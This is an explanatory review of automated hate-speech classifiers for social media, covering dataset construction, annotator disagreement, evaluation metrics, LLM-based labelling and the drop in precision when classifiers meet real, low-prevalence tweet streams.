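# Automated hate-speech classifiers for social media: accuracy, dialect and context bias, and transfer across cities

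## How a hate-speech classifier is built and how its errors are counted

A hate-speech classifier is a machine-learning system that reads a social media post and returns either a label, hateful or not, or a score for how likely the post is to be hateful. Platforms use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, and researchers use them to estimate how much hate there is in a place or period. Hate speech here means speech that attacks or demeans people because of a group characteristic such as race, religion or gender, though the exact wording differs between laws, platforms and datasets. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) note in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* that the United Kingdom, Canada and France prohibit some hate speech by law. In the United States, the First Amendment protects hate speech, and platforms restrict it under their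 own rules. Platforms and researchers automate classification because of the volume of posts. A 24-hour snapshot of Twitter from September 2022, used by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, contains 375 million public tweets and retweets.

Offensive language and toxicity both overlap with hate speech. Offensive language is profanity, insults or threats, which need not target anyone for a group characteristic. Toxicity is broader still. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) uses the common definition of rude or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. Three invented posts show the difference, with "Norlander" as a made-up nationality.

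- "She is a Norlander, so hide your wallet" demeans a woman for her nationality. It is hate speech, though mild and free of slurs.
- "Missed the damn bus again" attacks nobody, but many datasets count any profanity as offensive language.
- "Nobody here cares what you think, find another forum" has no swear word and mentions no group. It could still drive a person out of a conversation, which makes it toxic.

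A vicious racist insult would be all three. Tools differ in which of these they score. Perspective API, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit that much of the research relies on, returns a toxicity score and a separate score for attacks on identity. (The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.)

### Collecting and labelling posts

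Garg and colleagues describe building a classifier in four steps. A search returns posts, annotators label them, software converts the posts into numbers, and a model learns to predict the labels from those numbers. The wallet post can go through the same steps.

Hateful posts are hard to collect for a dataset because they are rare. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that 0.29% of tweets are hateful, averaged over eight languages. At that rate, a random sample of 25,000 tweets would contain about 70 hateful ones, which is very few to learn from. *HateDay* (2024) still used a random sample, of 240,000 labelled tweets from a single day. Most dataset builders instead search by keyword, which yields a higher share of hateful posts but narrows the kinds of hate a classifier learns.

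Davidson and colleagues started from Hatebase, a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hateful. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had used the terms, downloaded those users' timelines (85.4 million tweets), and drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets containing a listed term. The wallet post contains no slur, so this search would probably have missed it. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, also searched for more ordinary phrases, such as "she is", and would have caught the post. They wanted roughly 30% of their tweets to be offensive, so they dropped "they are" after a trial in which only 5.9% of the tweets it returned were offensive.

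People called annotators then label each post. Suppose three of them read the wallet post, and two choose "hate speech" while one chooses "offensive". The post enters the dataset as hate speech by majority vote, and the dataset doesn't record the dissenting label. Such splits are common. In the Davidson data, a majority of annotators labeled 5% of tweets as hate speech, but the annotators were unanimous on only 1.3%.

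These two collections recur throughout the research. The class counts for the first are from Wong's *Stronger Together* (2025) and cover the public release, which is a few tweets short of the 24,802 in the original paper.

| | Davidson dataset | OLID (Offensive Language Identification Dataset) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 24,783 tweets | 14,100 tweets |
| Search terms | Hatebase slurs and phrases | Everyday phrases, political words, replies to a news account, Twitter's own "unsafe" flag |
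| Annotators | Three or more crowd workers per tweet | Two crowd workers, a third if they disagreed |
| Labels | Hate speech 1,430 (5.8%); offensive 19,190 (77.4%); neither 4,163 (16.8%) | Offensive 4,640 (32.9%); not offensive 9,460 (67.1%) |

OLID's two further levels of label record whether an offensive tweet had a target, and whether that target was an individual (2,507 tweets), a group (1,152) or something else (430). The remaining 551 offensive tweets were untargeted swearing. OLID has no hate-speech label. The group category comes closest, but it includes groups defined by political affiliation, which most definitions of hate speech leave out. Results on the first level are therefore about offensive language. The dataset spread through a competition for which about 800 teams signed up and 115 submitted results (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019, *SemEval-2019 Task 6*). *Measuring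 Geographic Performance Disparities of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Lwowski, Rad and Rios, 2022) later used the first level to compare cities.

### Three generations of model

The oldest kind of model works from word counts. Davidson and colleagues counted single words, pairs and triples in each tweet and weighted them by TF-IDF, which in its basic form multiplies a term's count in the post by log(N/n), where N is the number of posts in the collection and n the number that contain the term. Among 25,000 posts, a word found in half of them gets a factor of 0.7 and a word found in ten of them gets 7.8. Logistic regression then learns one weight *w* per term from the labelled posts, adds up the weighted values *x* together with a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

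score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

If the sum for the wallet post came to −0.6, its score would be 0.35. The post is likely to score low because "hide" and "wallet" appear mostly in harmless posts and the insult comes from what the whole sentence implies.

A fine-tuned classifier starts from a language model, typically BERT or the smaller DistilBERT, that has learned general patterns of a language from a large body of unlabelled text. The model represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, so "bird" in a sentence about gardens and "bird" as an insult get different representations. (Both "bird" and "charlie" are in the Hatebase list, so many innocent tweets got into the Davidson data.) Developers add a small output layer and continue training on labelled posts until the scores come close to the annotators' labels. Large models can be fine-tuned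 in the same way. *xList-Hate* (2026) did this with models of up to 27 billion parameters, with the output layer reading the model's internal state at the last token of the post.

A prompted LLM is a large language model that is given a definition or policy in its instructions and labels posts without task-specific training. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) distinguishes zero-shot prompts, which contain only instructions, from few-shot prompts, which add some labelled examples. The prompt that Tonneau and colleagues wrote for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 defines hate speech, lists five forms it often takes (threats, dehumanisation, support for hateful entities, derogation, subtler animosity), tells the model to treat merely offensive posts as non-hate, and asks for a single digit. A shorter prompt in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows the hate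 label only if a tweet expresses hatred toward a protected group, is intended to be derogatory, and aims to humiliate or insult the group's members. The rule can be changed by rewriting the prompt, without labelling new posts, but the model may not apply the new rule. In *To Jev or Not?* (2026), Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos gave seven smaller instruction-following models each dataset's own definition. Agreement with the annotators clearly rose in 8 of 28 comparisons, clearly fell in 8, and did not clearly change in the other 12.

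### Counting the errors

The operator treats a post as hateful if its score is above a threshold, usually 0.5 by default. At that threshold, the wallet post, which scored 0.35, passes as harmless. Its annotators called it hate speech, so this is a false negative, or miss. A harmless post that the classifier flags is a false positive.

A confusion matrix tabulates decisions against labels. One for the classifier of Davidson and colleagues can be rebuilt approximately from their published rates. It was a word-count model that assigned each tweet to whichever of the three classes scored highest. It found 61% of the hateful tweets, and it wrongly flagged as hate about 5% of the offensive tweets and 2% of the innocuous ones. Applied to the class counts above, with "offensive" and "neither" merged, those rates give:

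| | Classifier: hate | Classifier: not hate | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators: hate | 872 | 558 | 1,430 |
| Annotators: not hate | 1,043 | 22,310 | 23,353 |
| Total | 1,915 | 22,868 | 24,783 |

Four measures follow from the table.

- Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags: 872 / 1,430 = 61%.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful: 872 / 1,915 = 46%. (The published figure is 44%; rounding in the 5% and 2% explains the gap.)
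- The false positive rate is the share of non-hateful posts that the classifier wrongly flags: 1,043 / 23,353 = 4.5%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.52. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot earn a good F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing.

More than half of the flagged tweets were not hateful, even though the false positive rate was only 4.5%, because there were so many more non-hateful tweets than hateful ones. These figures may overstate the classifier's accuracy, since the paper describes training the final model on the entire dataset and then using it to label each tweet, and a model does better on posts it was trained on.

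Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is close to useless here because the classifier scores 93.5%, while a program that labelled every tweet "not hate" would score 94.2%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the classifier's accuracy on hateful posts with its accuracy on non-hateful posts. In the table, it is 78%.

An F1 score averaged over classes can hide poor performance on hate speech. Davidson and colleagues report an overall F1 of 0.90, but the F1 for hate speech alone is about 0.51. The overall figure mostly reflects the offensive class, which contains three quarters of the tweets. Macro-F1 gives every class equal weight. Wong fine-tuned a multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, on the same data and got a weighted F1 of 0.86 but a macro-F1 of 0.59. When Wong ran the model on monthly samples of 10,000 tweets from New Zealand and the United States, covering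 five years, it labelled none of the tweets as hate speech.

All of these numbers except average precision, explained next, are calculated at a single threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch the wallet post but also flag every harmless post that scores between 0.3 and 0.5, so recall would rise and precision would usually fall. The default threshold is often a poor choice. When Paschalides and colleagues used 200 labelled posts to pick a new threshold for one small model, its macro-F1 on one dataset rose from 0.674 to 0.718 with no other change.

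Average precision summarises a classifier's performance across all thresholds. It is calculated by ranking the posts from highest score to lowest, taking the precision at each hateful post (the share of posts down to that point that are hateful), and averaging those values. If ten posts include three hateful ones, at ranks 1, 3 and 6, the values are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average precision is 0.72. This approximates the area under the curve of precision against recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random ranking of a large collection scores about the prevalence, the true share of hateful posts. Average precision requires a score to rank the posts by. GPT-5.1 returned only a 0 or a 1, so Tonneau and colleagues could report just one precision and one recall for it in each language.

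By these measures, the newest generation does not always score highest. Paschalides and colleagues tested all three generations on HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and the lightly moderated network Gab, labelled hate, offensive or normal. Logistic regression on TF-IDF reached a macro-F1 of 0.639, fine-tuned DistilBERT 0.629, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, prompted, 0.604. Sol labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hate. The comparison favours the two trained models because they learned from HateXplain's labels, whereas Sol used a definition from the Davidson paper, as HateXplain's instructions are unpublished. The order reverses on HateCheck, a set of short cases that researchers wrote to test specific abilities, such as telling a threat from a quotation of one. Sol scored 0.976 on the simpler choice between hate and non-hate, and the DistilBERT trained on HateXplain scored 0.334. *Same Sentence,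 Different Construct* (2026) reports balanced accuracies between 0.953 and 0.966 for four other LLMs on HateCheck.

The accuracy gaps between kinds of classifier can also be small. On posts from Gab and Reddit, *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) reports an accuracy of 88.9% for a word-count model, 90.8% for DistilBERT and 91.9% for the open-weight LLM gpt-oss-20b. Another LLM, Gemma-7B, scored lowest, at 85.6%. The older kinds also remain in use because they cost less. Sol cost $1.18 per thousand texts in the test by Paschalides and colleagues, so classifying that single day of Twitter posts once would cost about $440,000.

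### Three uses of a classifier

How much an error matters depends on what the platform does with flagged posts. If it automatically deletes every post that scores above the threshold, each false positive removes a post that broke no rule. Automatic removal needs both high precision and high recall, but Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that gave both in any of the eight languages they studied.

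Sorting posts for human review is less demanding than removing them automatically, because the classifier only has to put hateful posts near the top of a queue and moderators make the decision. The same tools did much better at this task, with about half of the hateful tweets among the 3.2% with the highest scores. The relevant measures are average precision and recall within the part of the queue that moderators can review. A false positive takes up a moderator's time instead of removing a user's post.

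The remaining use is measurement, in which a researcher runs the classifier over many posts and reports the flagged share as the amount of hate. Only the total matters here. The classifier in the confusion matrix flags 1,915 tweets where annotators found 1,430, so it would report 7.7% hate instead of 5.8%, an overestimate of a third. Davidson and colleagues noticed the effect in their own errors, some of which were quoted rap lyrics. False positives and misses also offset each other in the total. If the classifier had made 558 false positives to match its 558 misses, it would have reported the correct total despite mislabelling 1,116 tweets.

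## Who decides that a post is hateful

Recall, precision and the other measures treat the annotators' label as the right answer, so they measure how well a classifier agrees with particular people who followed particular instructions. The invented wallet post counted as hate speech because two of three annotators chose that label. If one of those two had chosen differently, a classifier that did not flag the post would have been scored as correct.

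### Two kinds of instruction

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims a dataset builder can have. In prescriptive labelling, annotators set their opinions aside and apply one written definition, answering a question such as "Does this post break the attached rules?" In descriptive labelling, they give their own opinions, answering a question such as "Do you find this post hateful?"

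A platform that wants to enforce a policy needs prescriptive labels, which annotators assign by following a written rule. If two annotators disagree, either one has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, so the builder can correct the label or rewrite the rule. Outsiders can also read the rule and object to it. But prescriptive labels can't show what users think of a post.

Descriptive labels, like survey answers, can show which posts divide opinion and whether one group finds a kind of post more hurtful than another group does. But fairly representing a population's opinion of a single post takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators from that population, and most datasets have far fewer. Disagreement is also harder to interpret, because a dissenting label may be an honest opinion or a mistake. Descriptive labels are a poor basis for enforcing a rule, since the annotators weren't applying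 one.

Most existing datasets fit neither description, Röttger and colleagues argue, because their builders neither asked for opinions nor ruled them out.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave a post the same label. Suppose three annotators label four posts:

| Post | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Pairs that agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
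| Wallet post | hate | hate | not hate | 1 of 3 |
| Joke about Norlanders | hate | not hate | not hate | 1 of 3 |
| Missed bus | not hate | not hate | not hate | 3 of 3 |
| "Find another forum" | not hate | not hate | not hate | 3 of 3 |

Eight of the twelve pairs agree, or 67%. That sounds respectable, but most of the labels are "not hate", so annotators who labelled at random in the same proportions would often agree too. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

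κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A quarter of the labels are "hate", so Pₑ = 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625, and κ = (0.667 − 0.625) / 0.375 = 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so these annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement between annotators, Dₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ, using the formula α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ. It includes a correction for small samples, which makes it 0.19 here, but the correction makes little difference in large datasets. Alpha can be calculated even when some labels are missing, and it can treat ratings that are close together on a scale as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart.

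Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions affect agreement between annotators. They split 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 tweets from the Davidson dataset. The first group gave personal opinions and agreed 73.9% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.20. The second group had detailed guidelines and reached 93.7% and 0.78. The third group answered the same prescriptive question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech, which was not enough to make them apply a shared standard. They agreed no more than the opinion group did (72.5% and 0.15).

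Large datasets tend to fall between these results. In the multi-country Twitter study by Tonneau and colleagues, kappa for labeling tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 to 0.65 across languages.

### Annotators' beliefs

Which posts people consider hateful also varies with their politics and their beliefs about race. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black but contained no swearing, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English used by many, not all, African Americans. The other five contained swear words. Participants then filled in questionnaires, including one on racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and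 resentment of minorities. The table gives the correlations between their questionnaire scores and how racist they thought the posts were.

| Participant's view | Anti-Black posts | AAE posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (just short of significant) |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | no significant link |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | no significant link |

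The correlations are much stronger for the anti-Black posts than for the AAE posts. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts and less than 1% for the AAE posts. None of the questionnaires predicted how offensive participants found the AAE posts.

A second study had fewer annotators (173) and more posts (571), with six annotators per post. It found a clearer link for AAE posts, which conservative annotators rated as more offensive and more racist. Some of these posts contained swearing or slurs, though, and the link was strong for posts with a reclaimed slur, one that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. Black and white annotators did not differ in their ratings of AAE in either study, so recruiting more Black annotators might not change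 the labels much. Röttger and colleagues note that, in an earlier experiment, telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect reduced racial bias in the labels but did not remove it.

All these participants were giving their own opinions. Detailed guidelines would probably narrow the gaps, but Sap and colleagues did not test that.

### Annotators' countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compares how people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled the same 1,580 English posts. The dataset, CREHate, combines 980 posts from a mostly American collection with 150 from each of the other four countries. Five annotators per country labelled each post as hate or non-hate after reading a United Nations definition of hate speech, and the majority's choice became that country's label.

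The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Those from Australia and Britain matched most often (83.7%), and those from Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%). One post called someone a "pikey", a British slur for Travellers, and was labelled hate in every country except Australia. Another complained that Malays act "holier than thou". Australian and British annotators labelled it hate, but those in Singapore, where the post came from, did not. Lee and colleagues examined 400 of the disputed posts and found that sarcasm was the most common source of disagreement, followed by annotators' own views on divisive topics.

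Most of this disagreement would exist without any national differences. The researchers also drew two random groups of five from each post's 25 annotators, ignoring nationality, and these groups agreed on 81% of posts, compared with an average of 78.8% for pairs of countries. Nationality therefore added about two percentage points of disagreement on average, and seven for Singapore and South Africa. Even the seven-point gap may partly reflect recruitment, since the Singaporean annotators came from a different crowdsourcing platform. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) adds that Singaporeans in CREHate agreed less with one another than with Americans.

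A larger study, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), found a similar pattern when 4,309 people in 21 countries rated how offensive English comments were. Ratings were highest in the Arab countries and Latin America, but differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for world region. The regional differences persisted among the half of participants who saw a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language.

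Some regional differences may reflect how well participants understood the comments. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) report in *D3CODE*, which describes the same data, that North Americans said they did not understand 6% of the comments, compared with 2% in East Asia and in Sub-Saharan Africa. Native speakers are unlikely to understand English less well, so some participants in other regions may have rated comments they had misread.

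Country still matters for a dataset if nearly all its posts come from one or two places. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, surveyed 75 hate-speech datasets in eight languages and traced the authors of tweets through location tags and profiles. Most of the English tweets they could place came from the United States and Britain, while India, Nigeria and Pakistan had far fewer than their numbers of English speakers would suggest. Chile and Spain dominated in Spanish, and Jordan in Arabic. (They could place only 8% of the posts in the English datasets.)

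None of the English datasets recorded the origins of both the posts and the annotators. One did record its annotators' countries, and 48% of those who labelled its English tweets were in Venezuela. Annotators can mislabel posts from countries other than their own. "Paki", for example, is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan but a racial slur in Britain, so annotators need to know where a post came from to label it.

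### What a majority vote removes

Suppose that one in ten annotators is a Norlander, and that "go count your herring" is a taunt that people used to shout at Norlander immigrants. Every Norlander recognises it, and nobody else does. Three annotators picked at random label a post containing the taunt by majority vote. The post is labelled "hate" only if at least two of them are Norlanders, which has a probability of 2.8%. Otherwise the dataset records it as harmless, and a classifier trained on the data learns to treat the taunt as harmless. Adding annotators makes this worse, since with five the probability of a "hate" label falls to 0.9%.

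Annotators often disagree about how to label a post. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined the individual labels in HateXplain, which had three annotators per post, and found disagreement on 48.7% of the training posts. They then fine-tuned BERT on the majority labels. It matched the majority on 80% of the test posts with unanimous labels and 58% of the disputed ones.

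Training on the proportions of votes instead of the winning label did not help, and neither did modeling each annotator's labels separately and averaging the results. Part of the gap comes from the test itself, because when annotators split two to one on a post, a classifier that predicts the minority label is scored as wrong.

### Language models as annotators

An LLM can label posts far more cheaply than people can, but it has its own standard for what counts as hate. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, measured that standard for nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The models answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from its sentiment to whether it called for genocide, and human annotators had already answered the same questions. The analysis assumes that

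log-odds of choosing one answer over the next milder one = θ − δ − α − τ

where θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ the difficulty of the question, α the severity of the rater and τ the size of the step between the two answers. A rater with a high α needs more hatefulness before choosing the stronger answer.

All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median human did. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily. The standard also varied with the target. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the analysis predicted, while most flagged comments about gay people less readily. Reversing the order of the questions nearly halved the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose a stronger answer, though the effect was significant only for the four least capable models.

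Agreement between models is weak evidence that their labels are sound. On the question about violence, alpha among the nine models was 0.76, yet they used the five answer options inconsistently, and a stronger answer did not always indicate a more hateful comment. Agreement between models can also be low even when one of them closely matches human judgments. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models on comments from Singapore. The best reached a kappa of 0.91 in a manual check, but agreement across models peaked at about 0.42.

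LLMs can be more useful for estimating what a group thinks. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with the views of at least 50 members of each group. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of labels from three to five women.

A single yes-or-no label is a very noisy estimate of a percentage. If 40% of a group find a comment toxic, one member's label (0 or 1) has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the average of four labels has 0.06. A model that always answers 60% is wrong by 20 points, but its squared error is only 0.04. Averaging more labels reduces the expected error, however, while asking the model again does not. Errors were also larger for smaller and more narrowly defined groups, whose views are the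 most likely to be lost in a majority vote.

Describing the annotator to the model helps only a little. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of eight traits, such as age, race and politics, on five small open models. The best result on toxicity was a weighted kappa of 0.32, up from 0.28 with no description, and using all eight traits never worked best. Even without such prompting, models resemble some groups of people more than others. In most of the comparisons in *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), they were closest to women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 in Sub-Saharan Africa.

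### Is there a true label?

Many researchers conclude from disagreements like these that a post has no single true label. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Careful annotators who read the same post give it different labels.
2. Often they have understood the post in the same way and differ over how bad it must be to count as hate.
3. No fact independent of people's judgement settles how bad that is.
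4. A majority vote therefore records the most common view in one pool of annotators, and another pool could produce another label.
5. So a label can be correct by a given group's standard or a given rule, but not simply true.

The first step is well supported. For the second, Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words that HateXplain annotators highlighted as reasons for their labels. Among pairs of annotators who split between "hate" and "offensive", 58% highlighted largely the same words, and some highlighted exactly the same ones. That makes careless reading a less likely explanation for their disagreement, although three annotators per post are too few to rule it out.

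The third step is the most open to challenge, because people can disagree about a question that has a right answer. Participants with more racist beliefs saw less racism in posts such as the one about Black doctors, and one can say they were mistaken rather than holding another valid view. Sap and colleagues themselves count the under-detection of anti-Black posts as a harm. Someone who takes this position can accept that labels depend on who gives them and still think some are better than others.

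A practical reply avoids the third step. A platform has to keep or remove each post whatever philosophers conclude, and it can write its rule in advance, so that the true label is the one that follows from the rule. Platforms do work this way. Röttger and colleagues mention leaked guidelines for Facebook moderators that ran to 300 pages. In their own experiment, people applied detailed guidelines consistently, though it covered only 200 tweets.

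The reply works for a platform that tests a classifier on labels made under its own rule. Someone still has to choose the rule, and high agreement shows only that annotators applied it consistently, not that the rule is a good one. The reply is weaker for most public datasets, which were labelled without such a detailed rule, and for a researcher who wants to know how many posts in their own feeds the people of a city would consider hateful. That researcher needs descriptive labels from those people. Because datasets define hate differently, the same post can be correctly labelled hateful in one and not hateful in another, which is one reason classifiers lose accuracy on datasets they weren't trained on.

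## Accuracy on benchmarks and on real posts

A classifier that scores well in tests, even on carefully labelled posts, can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags on a real platform. Hateful posts are rare on real platforms but usually common in the collections researchers test on, and that difference alone can cause the problem.

### The effect of prevalence

In a balanced test of 100,000 posts, a classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate would flag 40,000 of the 50,000 hateful posts and 2,500 of the 50,000 harmless ones. Its precision would be 40,000 / 42,500, or 94%.

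Now suppose that only 0.7% of 100,000 posts are hateful. The classifier flags 560 of the 700 hateful posts and 5% of the 99,300 harmless ones, which is 4,965. Precision falls to 560 / 5,525, or about 10%, because a larger share of the posts are harmless, even though the classifier's error rate on each kind of post is the same as before.

The relationship is simplest in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × recall / false positive rate

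The last factor is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. In the balanced test, the odds that a post is hateful start at 1 to 1, and a flag raises them to 16 to 1. At a prevalence of 0.7% they start at 1 to 142, and a flag raises them only to about 1 to 9. The table shows the results of the same two rates at other levels of prevalence, per 100,000 posts.

| Prevalence | Where it occurs | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
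| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | A balanced test | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 5.8% | The Davidson dataset | 4,640 | 4,710 | 50% |
| 1.7% | Indian tweets in *HateDay* | 1,360 | 4,915 | 22% |
| 0.7% | The average in *HateDay* | 560 | 4,965 | 10% |
| 0.29% | The average found by Tonneau and colleagues | 232 | 4,986 | 4% |

If 0.7% of posts are hateful, this classifier would need a false positive rate of 0.56%, or about one harmless post in 180, for half of its flags to be correct. For 90% to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 1,600.

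Recall and the false positive rate also differ between test sets and real feeds. Test sets built by searching for slurs include harmless posts that contain slurs, which are harder to tell from hate speech than most other harmless posts. The false positive rate may therefore be lower on a real feed than on the test set. Recall may be lower too, because the test set contains only the kinds of hate speech that the search could find. Measuring the combined effect requires testing the classifier on a random sample of posts.

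### Testing on random tweets

*HateDay* randomly sampled 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and another 20,000 from each of four countries where Twitter users mainly write in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three annotators per sample practised on older datasets until their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) reached 0.7. They then labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under detailed guidelines. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

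The team then tested Perspective API's identity-attack score, up to five of the most downloaded open classifiers for each language or country, and two prompted LLMs with 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. Every model scored the random tweets and a sample from existing academic datasets. The models also scored HateCheck's short test cases where these existed in the right language. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

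A figure of 9.4% means that about nine in ten of the tweets ranked at or above a typical hateful one are not hateful. This figure is an average over all the models, including weak ones, and it rises to about 20% when only the best model for each language or country is included.

The three figures can't be compared directly, because a random ranking would score about 0.7% on these tweets but more than 50% on HateCheck, where most cases are hateful. The models were therefore much better than chance on real tweets. They were still too inaccurate to use without human review, since even the best model for each sample never exceeded 50% on both precision and recall at the same threshold. The highest F1 was 47%, for India.

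Results varied widely between the countries, although all four samples came from places where Twitter users mainly write in English.

| Country | Tweets that are hateful | Best model on random tweets | Its average precision on academic datasets | Its average precision on random tweets (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 1.7% | Perspective API | 61.9% | 42.9% (±5.8) |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | A classifier built for Nigerian Twitter | 65.7% | 30.9% (±1.3) |
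| United States | 0.5% | Perspective API | 52.9% or 58.9% | 12.3% (±3.4) |
| Kenya | 0.2% | Perspective API | 31.6% | 9.1% (±6.1) |

(The paper gives two figures for the American academic datasets. Its interval for Nigeria is also surprisingly narrow for a sample with about 60 hateful tweets. For Perspective API on the same tweets, it was ±6.5.)

The best model reached 37.7% in French and 34.1% in Spanish, but only 10.1% in English and 6.5% in Turkish, which Perspective API does not officially support. The five European languages averaged 23.1% and the other three 9.3%.

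Benchmarks were also a poor guide for choosing a model. Of six English models, a RoBERTa classifier from Facebook had the highest average precision on both the academic datasets (55.3%) and HateCheck (98.7%), but it came fourth on random tweets (4.2%). An Indonesian classifier fell from 90.2% on academic data to 3.5% on random tweets. Some of these academic scores are probably inflated, because the academic collections combine all the existing datasets the team could find and may include posts the models were trained on.

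### What the classifiers got wrong

Much of the loss of precision came from mistaking offensive tweets for hateful ones. Among the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample, an average of 32.3% were offensive but not hateful. In Arabic, English and Portuguese, and in the American and Kenyan samples, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones even among the highest-scoring tweets. Davidson and colleagues had described the same confusion in 2017, but it lowers precision more in a random sample of tweets. In Portuguese, there were 19 offensive tweets for every hateful one. A classifier that flagged 80% of the hateful tweets and only 10% of the offensive ones would flag 1.9 offensive tweets for every 0.8 hateful ones, so its precision could not exceed 30%, even if it never flagged a neutral tweet.

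In 10 of the 12 samples, attacks on political groups made up a larger share of the hateful tweets that classifiers missed than of all hateful tweets. *HateDay* counts such attacks, for example "Greens are vermin", as hate speech, but few academic datasets cover them. They accounted for 66% of the hate in the German sample. Gender-based hate was overrepresented among the misses in 7 samples, while religious and racial hate, which datasets cover better, was usually underrepresented.

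To test whether this mismatch explains the scores, the team measured how closely the targets of academic datasets resembled the targets of real hate in each language or country. They used cosine similarity, which compares two lists of shares, *a* and *b*:

similarity = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Suppose 10% of datasets deal with politics, 50% with religion and 40% with gender. The similarity between the two distributions is 0.98 in a country where those targets receive 10%, 60% and 30% of the hate. It is 0.42 in a country where they receive 70%, 10% and 20%.

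Across the 12 samples, this similarity correlated with average precision (0.76). The number of labelled posts available did not correlate significantly with average precision (−0.47, p = 0.127). English had 590,142 labelled posts and French had 18,071, yet the best French score was almost four times the best English score.

The correlation suggests that a dataset builder would gain more from covering the right targets than from collecting more posts of the same kind. But the evidence is weak, because there are only 12 data points and the English and American ones rely on the same academic datasets. The calculation also doesn't adjust for prevalence. Higher prevalence raises average precision by itself, and India had both the highest prevalence and the highest score. Some of the mismatch also comes from differing definitions of hate speech. For example, a classifier that passed "Greens are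 vermin" was consistent with its training labels, which excluded political hate.

### How far the results reach

The figures are least certain for places with little hate. The Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets, so each one moves recall by more than three percentage points, and Kenya's average precision could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 15%. All the tweets came from one platform on one day, and the annotators judged text without images or video. Platforms' own systems may do better because they can use private models and private information, such as a user's history and reports from other users.

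The LLM results are the most dated. Both models were small, and the team asked them only whether a post was "hateful" or "non-hateful", without giving a definition. The team ran the prompt three times per tweet and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. This score has only four possible values, so it ranks tweets crudely, which probably lowered the models' average precision.

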